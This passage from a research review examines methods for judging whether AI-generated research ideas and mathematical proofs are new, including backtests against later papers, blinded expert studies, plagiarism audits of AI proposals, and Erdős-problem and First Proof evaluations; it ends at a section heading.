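Liu and colleagues used later publication to choose ideas that a check should pass. Other researchers use it to evaluate a system's ideas. They pick a date, have the system generate ideas from papers published before it, and search for those ideas in papers published afterwards. A match suggests that researchers found the idea worth pursuing and, if nothing earlier matches, that the idea was new at the time. The absence of a match shows very little, since researchers may not have pursued the idea yet.

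Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, applied this to 200 ideas from Meta's Llama 3.3, with a cut-off of June 2023 and a pool of 27,589 later papers on AI. Each later paper received an impact score,

$$h=0.6\,\hat c+0.4\,v$$

where $\hat c$ is its citation count, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $v$ is 1 if a leading conference accepted it and 0 if not. An idea's score is the highest $h$ among the papers that match it, or zero if none do. The model searched the literature before writing half of the ideas, and 81% of these matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. A second language model rated the ideas written without a search as more novel. Among the ideas written with one, the more novel the rating, the lower the impact score tended to be (a correlation of −0.29).

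Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound original. This may be true, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Llama 3.3's training data run to December 2023, six months past the experiment's cut-off, so the model may have trained on some of the papers that it seemed to anticipate. The matching is also loose. Two texts match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but similarities between AI papers almost all fall between 0.91 and 0.98, so many matches probably share a topic and not a claim.

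A third explanation for the negative correlation is that the novelty ratings were roughly right. An idea that several groups publish within 30 months was probably an expected next step, and Simonton's formula would give it a low creativity score. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas.

Choi (2026), in *ShadowMiner v1*, found a similar pattern with a cleaner cut-off. ShadowMiner turns AI papers into a network of facts and looks for gaps, such as a method that nobody has tested on a dataset that competing methods use. A language model then writes hypotheses to fill the gaps. Choi set the cut-off at 1 January 2026, ten days after the release of the model that wrote the hypotheses. Another model, OpenAI's o3, compared 103 hypotheses with papers published after that date and found matches for 40. As a control, o3 compared the hypotheses with papers on unrelated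 topics and found only one match.

Before the comparison, a panel of models labelled each hypothesis as new or already existing. Of the 21 labelled as existing, 12 matched a later paper, compared with 24 of the 71 labelled as new. With so few hypotheses, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Choi suggests that existing ideas come from busy areas of research, which keep producing similar papers. If so, the number of later matches partly measures how crowded an area is. The panel's overall quality scores did not predict which hypotheses would match.

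The share of matches also depends on how strict the judge is. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism (2026)* reports that 5.8% of its best system's hypotheses matched later papers, after a stronger model rechecked each match against a higher standard. We can learn little about which system has better ideas by comparing rates of 5.8%, 39% and 81% from three different judges.

Published work can also be used to test the judges. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reconstructed the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. It then gave models the earlier papers that had inspired each one and asked them to write five questions. In 50 cases, two experts compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. One expert found the paper's question less obvious in 78% of cases,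 and the other in 56%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52%.

The experts said many of the model's questions were narrow and too close to one background paper. But when measured with embeddings, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the model's were. The comparison may favour the authors somewhat, since a model wrote out their questions after seeing what the finished papers contributed.

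*FAME (2026)* found that language models couldn't reliably distinguish high-impact papers from ordinary ones. It predicted impact better by measuring how well a paper fits the direction its field is moving. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but an idea that fits the trend is less likely to be surprising.

An earlier cut-off leaves more time for matching papers to appear, but makes it more likely that the model saw those papers in training. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery (2026)* recommends a cut-off at least four years back, so that researchers have had time to act on a good question, and uses the end of 2020 for a pilot study in astronomy. A script rejects any question that cites evidence from after the cut-off, but it can't detect what a model remembers from its training. Choi's cut-off largely avoids this problem, but left only about eight months for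 matching papers to appear. A model trained only on data from 2020 or earlier would avoid both problems, but it would be far weaker than the models people want to test.

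## Asking experts

Researchers often check automatic novelty scores against the judgement of human experts. But experts can judge similar ideas very differently depending on their instructions. In one experiment, reviewers rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In another, experts who were looking for copying concluded that about a quarter of AI-written documents, most of them from the same system, had copied earlier papers or borrowed heavily from them.

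### Rating ideas for novelty

For the first experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model (wording or organising its instructions) and address one of seven topics, such as bias, safety or mathematics.

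An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied an idea on the same topic as each human idea. The system searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic and discarded near-duplicates, leaving about 200. The model then ranked these by comparing them in pairs. Si also chose a third set by hand from the system's ideas.

Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, reviewed all three sets without knowing where each idea came from. To hide the source, every idea followed one template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The table shows the average scores from 298 reviews, on a scale of 1 to 10.

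| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher for novelty, a little under half a standard deviation. The difference remained significant when the researchers averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The differences in feasibility were not significant. The average novelty score in every set was below 6, which the review form defined as "reasonably novel", with probably enough new for a paper.

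Reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two random halves, used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gives 66.0% for an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. The average of a hundred reviews can still show a difference between two groups, but with so little agreement, the two to four reviews of a single idea are weak evidence.

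The comparison also favoured the AI system in one respect, because its entries were its top picks from about 200 ideas per topic. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea only after joining the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts almost the opposite task. They told the experts to presume that the documents were copied and to approach them with the mindset "Let me find the original paper to prove this point". AI had written all 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, using Si and colleagues' code to produce new proposals on subjects in which the experts specialised. Another four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist system.

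The experts scored how closely each document's method matched earlier work. When an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Source authors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Direct copy: the method matches one or two earlier papers part by part | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Combined borrowing: much of the method mixes parts of two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
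| 3 | Partial overlap: a fair resemblance to existing methods, but no exact match | 16 | – |
| 2 | Minor similarity: mostly new | 14 | – |
| 1 | Original: completely new | 2 | – |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents (24%). The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes the six whose source authors they couldn't reach.

The published counts imply that the experts originally gave 24 documents a 4 or a 5. In the confirmation step, source authors replied about 18 of these, and their replies lowered six to a 3 or a 2, so about a third of the accusations that could be checked did not hold up. If a third of the six unchecked cases also failed, 16 documents, or 32%, would still have a 4 or a 5.

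The sample may also exaggerate the rate. Each expert received five proposals and chose three to examine, and someone looking for copies will choose the proposals that seem familiar. Five of the 14 previously published examples were confirmed copies or borrowings, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals (19%). If none of the 24 proposals that the experts skipped was a copy, the rate for new proposals would be seven in 60, or 12%. However, Gupta and Pruthi think the experts probably missed some copies, because thorough checking takes so much work.

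A score of 4 describes recombination, and many respectable human papers would get one. Gupta and Pruthi call it plagiarism because the documents don't credit their sources. Some of the credit may be missing because the proposal template has no section for references. The scores also don't establish where the model got its methods. It may have trained on the earlier paper, found it in its literature search, or arrived at the same method independently, which would not be copying even though the method is old.

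The most informative document, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was evaluated in both studies. It proposes a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers. Si and colleagues' reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either humans or AI. Gupta and Pruthi's expert gave it a 5 for direct copying and matched its method, part by part, to a 2023 paper called "Generating with Confidence". For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed with the expert.

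### What the software missed

The new proposals had all passed the plagiarism filter in Si and colleagues' system, which compares each proposal with the ten most similar papers it can find. The filter had removed only about 1% of proposals. (In the audit described in the previous section, the same filter, with a newer model as judge and a fixed pool of papers, rejected almost everything.)

To test detection on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then asked two models whether each proposal was plagiarised, giving the models three levels of help.

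| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of the literature | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so most failures came from the search. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a search system that covers 45 million papers, did worse, detecting none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. On the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar suggested the right source for one and Turnitin for none.

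All 480 proposals in the test were plagiarised, so a program that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how often the models would wrongly flag original proposals.

Both search and the tests of it have improved since then. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), a report on a competition for plagiarism detectors, describes the competition's 2025 task as unrealistic because it put copied paragraphs into otherwise genuine papers. In the 2026 task, a paragraph could merge several sources, or one source could be spread over several paragraphs. The best system still found most of the sources, but sources may be harder to find in a proposal that renames every part of a method than in the competition's documents.

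### Why the two studies differ

The two results are compatible. Si and colleagues compared AI ideas with human ones, whereas Gupta and Pruthi estimated what share of AI documents were copies, without human documents for comparison. Both could be right if human researchers also propose old ideas fairly often.

Undetected copying could account for the higher novelty scores of the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study. Suppose that 24% of those ideas were copies, and that alert reviewers would have given them the lowest novelty score, 1, instead of the AI average of 5.64. The AI average would drop to 4.53, below the human average of 4.84. But if 10% of the human ideas were copies too, the human average would drop to 4.46, about level with the AI average.

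Nobody has run Gupta and Pruthi's search on human proposals written under the same conditions, but some reviewers in the first study complained that human ideas combined or slightly changed existing techniques. One described a human idea as program-of-thought, a known method, with a single extra step.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to having a human control. It divides each document into a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan, and checks whether any paper from 2025 or earlier already states each part. An earlier paper matched the approach in 3.43% of 1,136 human papers from 2026, compared with 0.26% of the same number of ideas in one model-written set. Human papers also overlapped more in their problems (19.1% against 12.7%). Some of the human overlap comes from research groups continuing their own work, which isn't plagiarism. The study also compares finished papers with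 bare ideas, and an odd or vague idea matches nothing. Still, the results don't support the assumption that human work would overlap less with earlier papers.

The experts' instructions probably explain part of the difference too. Si and colleagues' reviewers had to score feasibility, likely effectiveness and excitement as well as novelty, and they had no particular reason to suspect that a proposal was a disguised copy. Even so, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea wasn't new.

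Si and colleagues' reviewers also had little time. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each idea, including reading about a thousand words and writing more than 200. That is enough for a quick search, but searching for "resonance graph" would not lead to a paper about weighted adjacency matrices. A reader who already knows the paper can recognise it whatever the idea is called. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had an advantage here because they named their own specialities and received proposals to match, whereas Si and colleagues' reviewers picked two of seven broad topics.

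### Novelty scores that follow quality

Experts' opinion of a work's quality also affects their novelty scores. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out an idea from the first study. Whether a researcher got a human idea or an AI one was decided at random, and 19 got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and the code.

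| | Novelty before | Novelty after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. That difference was significant, but the difference between the two groups' final scores was not. Yet the methods hadn't changed, so they were no closer to earlier work than before.

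One possible explanation is that working code and results made it easier to recognise a familiar method behind an impressive name. The second set of reviewers also spent longer on each review, about 52 minutes. Another possible explanation is that weak results lowered every score, including novelty. Reviewers of the finished projects often criticised poor performance and missing comparisons, which reviewers of the ideas could only guess at. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

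Liu and Zhai found stronger signs of the second effect in reviews for ICLR, which asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty in 2022 and 2023. For each rating, they took the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers among those on which the reviewers largely agreed. The conference accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical novelty and rejected 99 of the 100 with low technical novelty, so a paper's group correctly predicted the decision for 93.5% of papers. For empirical novelty, the figure was 97.0%.

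Liu and Zhai then compared the reviewers' ratings with eight automatic scores. Seven had little or no correlation with the ratings, but RAG-Novelty had a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty. RAG-Novelty gives a language model a paper's title and abstract, along with statistics about similar papers. When the researchers replaced those statistics with the ones for a different paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so the model was evidently judging the title and abstract and ignoring the comparison with earlier work.

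Among accepted papers alone, reviewers' ratings no longer correlated with any automatic score. Liu and Zhai take this to suggest that RAG-Novelty had been predicting acceptance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group. The ratings therefore hardly varied, and even a perfect measure of novelty would have had little to correlate with. The swapped statistics are better evidence for their interpretation.

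The near-perfect match with acceptance may partly reflect Liu and Zhai's deliberate choice of extreme cases, and novelty and quality may be easier to separate in ordinary papers. The ICLR form also combined "novelty and significance" in a single rating, so reviewers who mixed the two were following instructions. Good researchers may also tend to have newer ideas. Even so, a program that detects only good writing and sound experiments could agree with these ratings very well, which is a problem for anyone testing an automatic novelty score.

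### Rating non-obviousness

Experts may give cleaner answers to a narrower question. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked five researchers with PhD-level training how readily they could have predicted that a proposal would work. This is close to what patent examiners ask about obviousness, and it is also one of the three factors in Simonton's creativity score.

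Language models wrote each proposal by taking one mechanism from a published paper, often in a distant field, and applying it to a scientific problem. One proposal used a method for forecasting the volatility of financial assets to predict activity in a zebrafish's brain. The mechanisms were already published, so the raters judged how obvious it was to apply them to the new problem. They read summaries of the source paper and the proposal, both rewritten in the same style, and gave a score from 1 (obvious) to 5 (not obvious at all).

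Experts rated 150 proposals, all of which had already beaten the best standard method in tests. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with a language model's scores for the same quality, so the model's scores only partly matched the experts' judgments. The experts gave an average rating of 3.64 to proposals from the team's own method, which gives the model only a little information about the problem while it looks for ideas. Proposals from a method that told the model to reason by analogy averaged 2.97.

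Each proposal had only one rater, whereas three professional writers judged each passage of fiction, so we can't know how often two experts would have agreed on a proposal. Two experts can disagree widely, as Sinhahajari and colleagues' did on how often a paper's question was less obvious than a model's. A rater's background also matters, since a neuroscientist who knows no finance may find the zebrafish proposal surprising even if an econometrician does not.

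Xu and colleagues also tested how well people and a language model agree on whether two descriptions express the same idea, a judgement most novelty checks rely on. The five researchers reviewed 150 pairs of proposals. They agreed with the model on 84% of the pairs it had classified as the same and 73% of those it had classified as different. They thought the other 27% of the "different" pairs expressed the same idea in different words.

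### Do experts undervalue new ideas?

If experts tend to dislike unfamiliar work, they will underrate model outputs that are really new. Xu and colleagues cite psychological research by Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe in which people choosing among ideas often preferred feasible and desirable ones to original ones.

Si and colleagues' first study suggests the opposite. Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.73 with their novelty scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores, so they apparently rewarded ideas that seemed new and cared little whether the ideas were hard to carry out. Both findings could hold, since people choosing an idea to pursue have to deal with the consequences, while reviewers rating a proposal on paper don't.

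But this correlation reflects only the novelty that reviewers noticed. A reviewer who doesn't understand why an unusual idea matters may give it low marks for both novelty and overall quality, and the correlation would stay high. To find such cases, researchers would have to follow low-rated ideas for years to see which turned out to be important.

### A sounder protocol

A better experiment would mix human and AI documents and tell every expert that some of the documents may repeat earlier work. For each document, every expert would look for the closest earlier paper and list what the document has that the paper lacks. Experts would then have a reason to search without having a thesis to prove. The list would also be more useful than a score out of ten, because other people can check it and it is harder to confuse with a judgment of quality.

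To hide which documents came from AI, experimenters should make the style uniform, rewrite the titles and even out the lengths. In Si and colleagues' study, the AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program could tell the titles of AI proposals from those of human papers with 94.2% accuracy.

The human documents should be proposals on the same topics, and their writers should have time to produce something they would actually work on. The sample also needs to be large enough, since with 12 copies among 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. A study would need about 160 documents of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 24% from one of 12%. At three documents per expert, that requires more than a hundred experts, and twice as many if two people check each document, which is the only way to measure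 their agreement.

The date limit on the papers experts consider should match what each document's writer could have read. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to consider only papers published by April 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended. But the system also searched the literature as it worked, so it could have borrowed from later papers. The limit should have been the day it ran. For a human proposal, the limit is the day the writer finished it.

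Every expert should have the same fixed time to search, preferably hours, and keep a record of the searches. They will still miss some copies, because no one can check every paper that might contain an idea. The experimenters can estimate how many by planting known copies among the documents, such as disguised published papers. If the experts find 30 of 40 planted copies and report copying in 24% of the other documents, the real rate is probably nearer 32%, provided that the planted copies are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

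Finally, the experimenters should ask the source authors about every accusation, including those against human writers, without revealing who or what wrote the document. Source authors know their own papers best, but they may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. In Gupta and Pruthi's study they rejected about a third of the accusations, which suggests that they can be fair. A second expert should also search for sources for some of the documents that the first expert cleared, because otherwise the checks can only lower the count.

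## Setting problems that have no published answer

An evaluator can set a problem whose answer nobody has published, rather than search for the source of an output. A model that solves the problem can't have copied the whole solution. Mathematics suits this method because experts or a program can check a proof without an answer key.

Evaluators can choose unsolved problems or ask researchers for results they have proved but not yet made public. Either way, evaluators need to know that no answer has been published, and mathematicians have repeatedly overlooked published answers.

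### Open on the website, solved in the library

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved questions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, put a list of them online, mainly for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine. By early 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems and marked 483 of them as solved. For the rest, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one.

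In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually retrieved existing solutions from the literature, which was still useful to Bloom's site.

Two months later a team at Google DeepMind tried the whole list. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on all 700 problems then marked open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded these, set aside 12 as ambiguous and sorted the other 200:

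| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a flawed or misread version of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, by finding a published solution | 5 |
| Correct, apparently by rediscovering a published solution | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Two of the five new answers solved a whole problem, and three solved part of one. One of the five followed immediately from published results. The team's experts thought none of the five deserved a research paper and some were at the level of graduate student exercises.

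Feng and colleagues once counted nine answers as new, but that number fell as they searched further and consulted outside experts. They found this stage harder than checking the mathematics, and they call their final classification an upper bound on novelty. For the three rediscoveries, they read the log of the agent's reasoning to make sure the agent hadn't taken the solutions directly from a paper. This check can't rule out that the model absorbed a solution in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

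Mislabelled problems also make up a larger share of a model's successes than of the list. If 16 of the 700 open problems had an overlooked solution, and the agent found or rediscovered half of them, that would account for the eight old answers in the table. It solved five of the other 684 problems. In that case, 2% of the list would be mislabelled but 62% of the good answers would be old, because a problem with a forgotten solution is usually much easier than one without.

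### A proof that stopped being the first

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public catalogue of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports several of Tao's cautions, including that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it.

Problem 281 shows how provisional the entries are. In January 2026 Neel Somani obtained a proof of it from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The literature turned out to contain a solution already, so this proof was not the first. Tao judged it "rather different" from earlier ones, so its method may still be new.

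GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 728 was the first to address the problem explicitly, but its methods closely resembled those of an earlier paper by Carl Pomerance, who then wrote a short note deriving the solution from that paper. Tao adds that the problem's original wording allowed trivial solutions, which partly explains why nobody had settled it.

In the same month, Tao observed that the solutions AI found by itself tended to be short and standard, while the more novel ones needed a lot of human work. That was a fair summary of the evidence then, but several results from the spring of 2026 don't fit it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers revised his opinion too. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) recalls that people could at first laugh off the Erdős solutions because many were already in the literature, but reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro has since produced a piece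 of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

### Degrees of contamination

A problem can be partly contaminated by earlier literature. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes of a problem's "degree of contamination", and Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the range. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in a way that can amount to legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

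Five Erdős problems that AI systems have answered show the range, starting with the most contaminated:

| Problem | What the literature already had |
|---|---|
| 333 | A full solution, although social media briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro with the first one |
| 1089 | An offhand remark in a 1981 paper that answers the question, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked it |
| 397 | A nearly identical problem from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad |
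| 728 | A paper whose methods also solve the problem |
| 1051 | Solutions to closely related problems, and a classical criterion that the new proof uses |

A yes-or-no contamination check would set problem 333 apart and treat the others alike. Problem 1089 is especially awkward because searching for it by name would miss a remark that doesn't mention the problem.

### Problems solved in private

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, asks colleagues for problems they have solved but not published. Someone has already proved each result, so a model can't fail because the problem is unsolvable. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten such problems in *First Proof* in February and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could attempt the problems.

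The organisers had first tested the questions on models to check that no answers were in the training data. Scientific American reported that an online solution to one question, from the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, soon surfaced anyway. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, but the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement.

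The organisers tightened the rules for a second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe:

- Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data.
- They then tried the problems on leading models under that condition. The organisers dropped one problem because a model reduced it at once to a published result, and another, at its author's request, because a model's search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed.
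- The organisers ran the four competing systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help.
- Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three experts to each solution.

For seven of the ten problems, the referees rated at least one solution as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with six or seven. For three problems, AI systems found arguments that differed from the human proof, and one of these, on differential equations with random terms, impressed the referees.

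The safeguards can't exclude solutions adapted from published proofs, as happened with Problem 2. Its contributor had earlier published a proof of an analogous theorem, and three systems solved the new problem by translating that proof. Several solutions copied the older paper's special terms, letter labels and phrasing, in places line by line, and none cited it. A search for matching n-grams would probably have found the source, even though no answer to Problem 2 had been published.

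The systems could also fetch some papers from the internet while they worked, so a solution may draw on a source that wasn't in the model's training data. The organisers planned a similar third batch for August to October 2026.

### Problems nobody has solved

FrontierMath Erdős returns to open problems but selects them more carefully. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site, based on their interest and apparent difficulty. Most have had decades of attention, so specialists would be likely to notice a solution. A web search doesn't give the same protection, because a solution to an obscure problem can sit unnoticed in an old paper.

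The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A separate program checks that the submission proves the right statement and adds no assumptions. The model has no internet access, but it has an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

At launch, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, a score of 3%. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0%. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom don't count this result in the score because the number of attempts and the settings varied.

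One of the five, problem 126, concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of $n$ whole numbers. For the set {1, 2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed minimum for a million numbers from about 14 primes to 1,000.

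GPT-6 Astra proved this result in all four attempts, using three arguments that Bloom considers distinct after a first look. This is modest evidence that the model wasn't reciting, because a model that had memorised one obscure proof would tend to produce it every time.

First Proof's referees can comment on novelty and missing citations, but each round needs dozens of experts, and its problems are no longer secret once the organisers publish them. FrontierMath Erdős needs no referees and can test each new model on the same conjectures, dropping any whose solutions appeared before the model's training cutoff. However, Lean checks only correctness. The score also understates mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Neither test measures whether a model can ask a good new question, which some mathematicians consider the harder part of research.

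### Successes without the attempts

Tao complains that people announce AI successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the result "a numerator without a denominator". In a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, only 1% to 2% had succeeded as of early 2026, and most of the successes were on the easier problems.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, at a cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 20 problems in total, the cost per solved problem was up to $4,000, and if it had tried 500, up to $100,000.

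On 6 October OpenAI released far more, 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says mathematicians came to call this the "Mathpocalypse". The number of successes doesn't show how many problems the model tried, which affects the share of new results as well as the cost. Suppose the model tried 4,000 problems, 2% of them had an overlooked solution, as in the Erdős list, and it produced half of those solutions. Then 40 of the 372 successes, or 11%, would be old. If it tried only 1,000, the same assumptions give 10 old successes, or 3%. Both shares are far below the 62% for Aletheia's answers. Problems wrongly listed as open distort the results less as models get better at solving the truly open ones.

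Even when success rates are known, they can't be used to rank models that tried different problems, because famous conjectures are much harder than forgotten ones.

Checking also takes time. After GPT-5.5 came out, Tao counted nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions to Erdős problems that were still awaiting assessment. The October papers added hundreds more results for experts to compare with earlier work.

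### Does a new theorem need a new technique?

Setting an open problem guarantees at most that the claim is new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everybody had missed, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

Experts have had time to examine the solution to Erdős problem 1196. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, obtained it in April 2026 from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Each set $A$ has a score:

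$$f(A)=\sum_{n\in A}\frac{1}{n\ln n}$$

For {4, 6, 9} this is 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.32. Erdős conjectured that the highest possible score falls toward 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture, had tried to prove this one and got stuck.

In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead started with a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that nobody had applied to this kind of question. Its proof was poorly written, so Tao and Lichtman shortened it to bring out the idea. They already see other uses for the idea, though Tao thinks it is too early to judge its long-term significance.

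The proof is a recombination because it used a known formula in a new place, as the leak-detection method did with the microphone. Unlike with problem 728, able people had a reason to look for this combination and didn't find it. Evaluators could count others' failed attempts as evidence that a result wasn't obvious, as patent examiners do, if they can establish that somebody really tried.

People had certainly tried to solve the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than $n$. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved this conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, and the number theorist Will Sawin then showed that $\varepsilon$ can be more than 0.014.

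The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* attributes the success to the model's assumption that Erdős was wrong and its persistence in applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. On this account, the technique was old, and the choice of direction and the persistence were new. The article also says that a language model was "of course" working with ideas that mathematicians had already explored, but this is an assumption about language models in general. To check it for this result, a reader would need to see which earlier papers supplied which steps. Bloom calls the disproof, along with two other AI solutions to famous Erdős problems, a watershed for AI research in mathematics. The two assessments are compatible, because a result can matter enormously to a field without introducing a new method.

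No expert can yet give such an account of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm the next day that every step is valid. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

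The proof's length is weak evidence about its technique. Some of the length may come from standard results that Lean's library lacks and a model has to rebuild. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the event to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which astonished expert players. Unlike the Go players, who could see the move on the board, mathematicians still have to find the idea behind the Riemann proof.

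### Scoring the route of a proof

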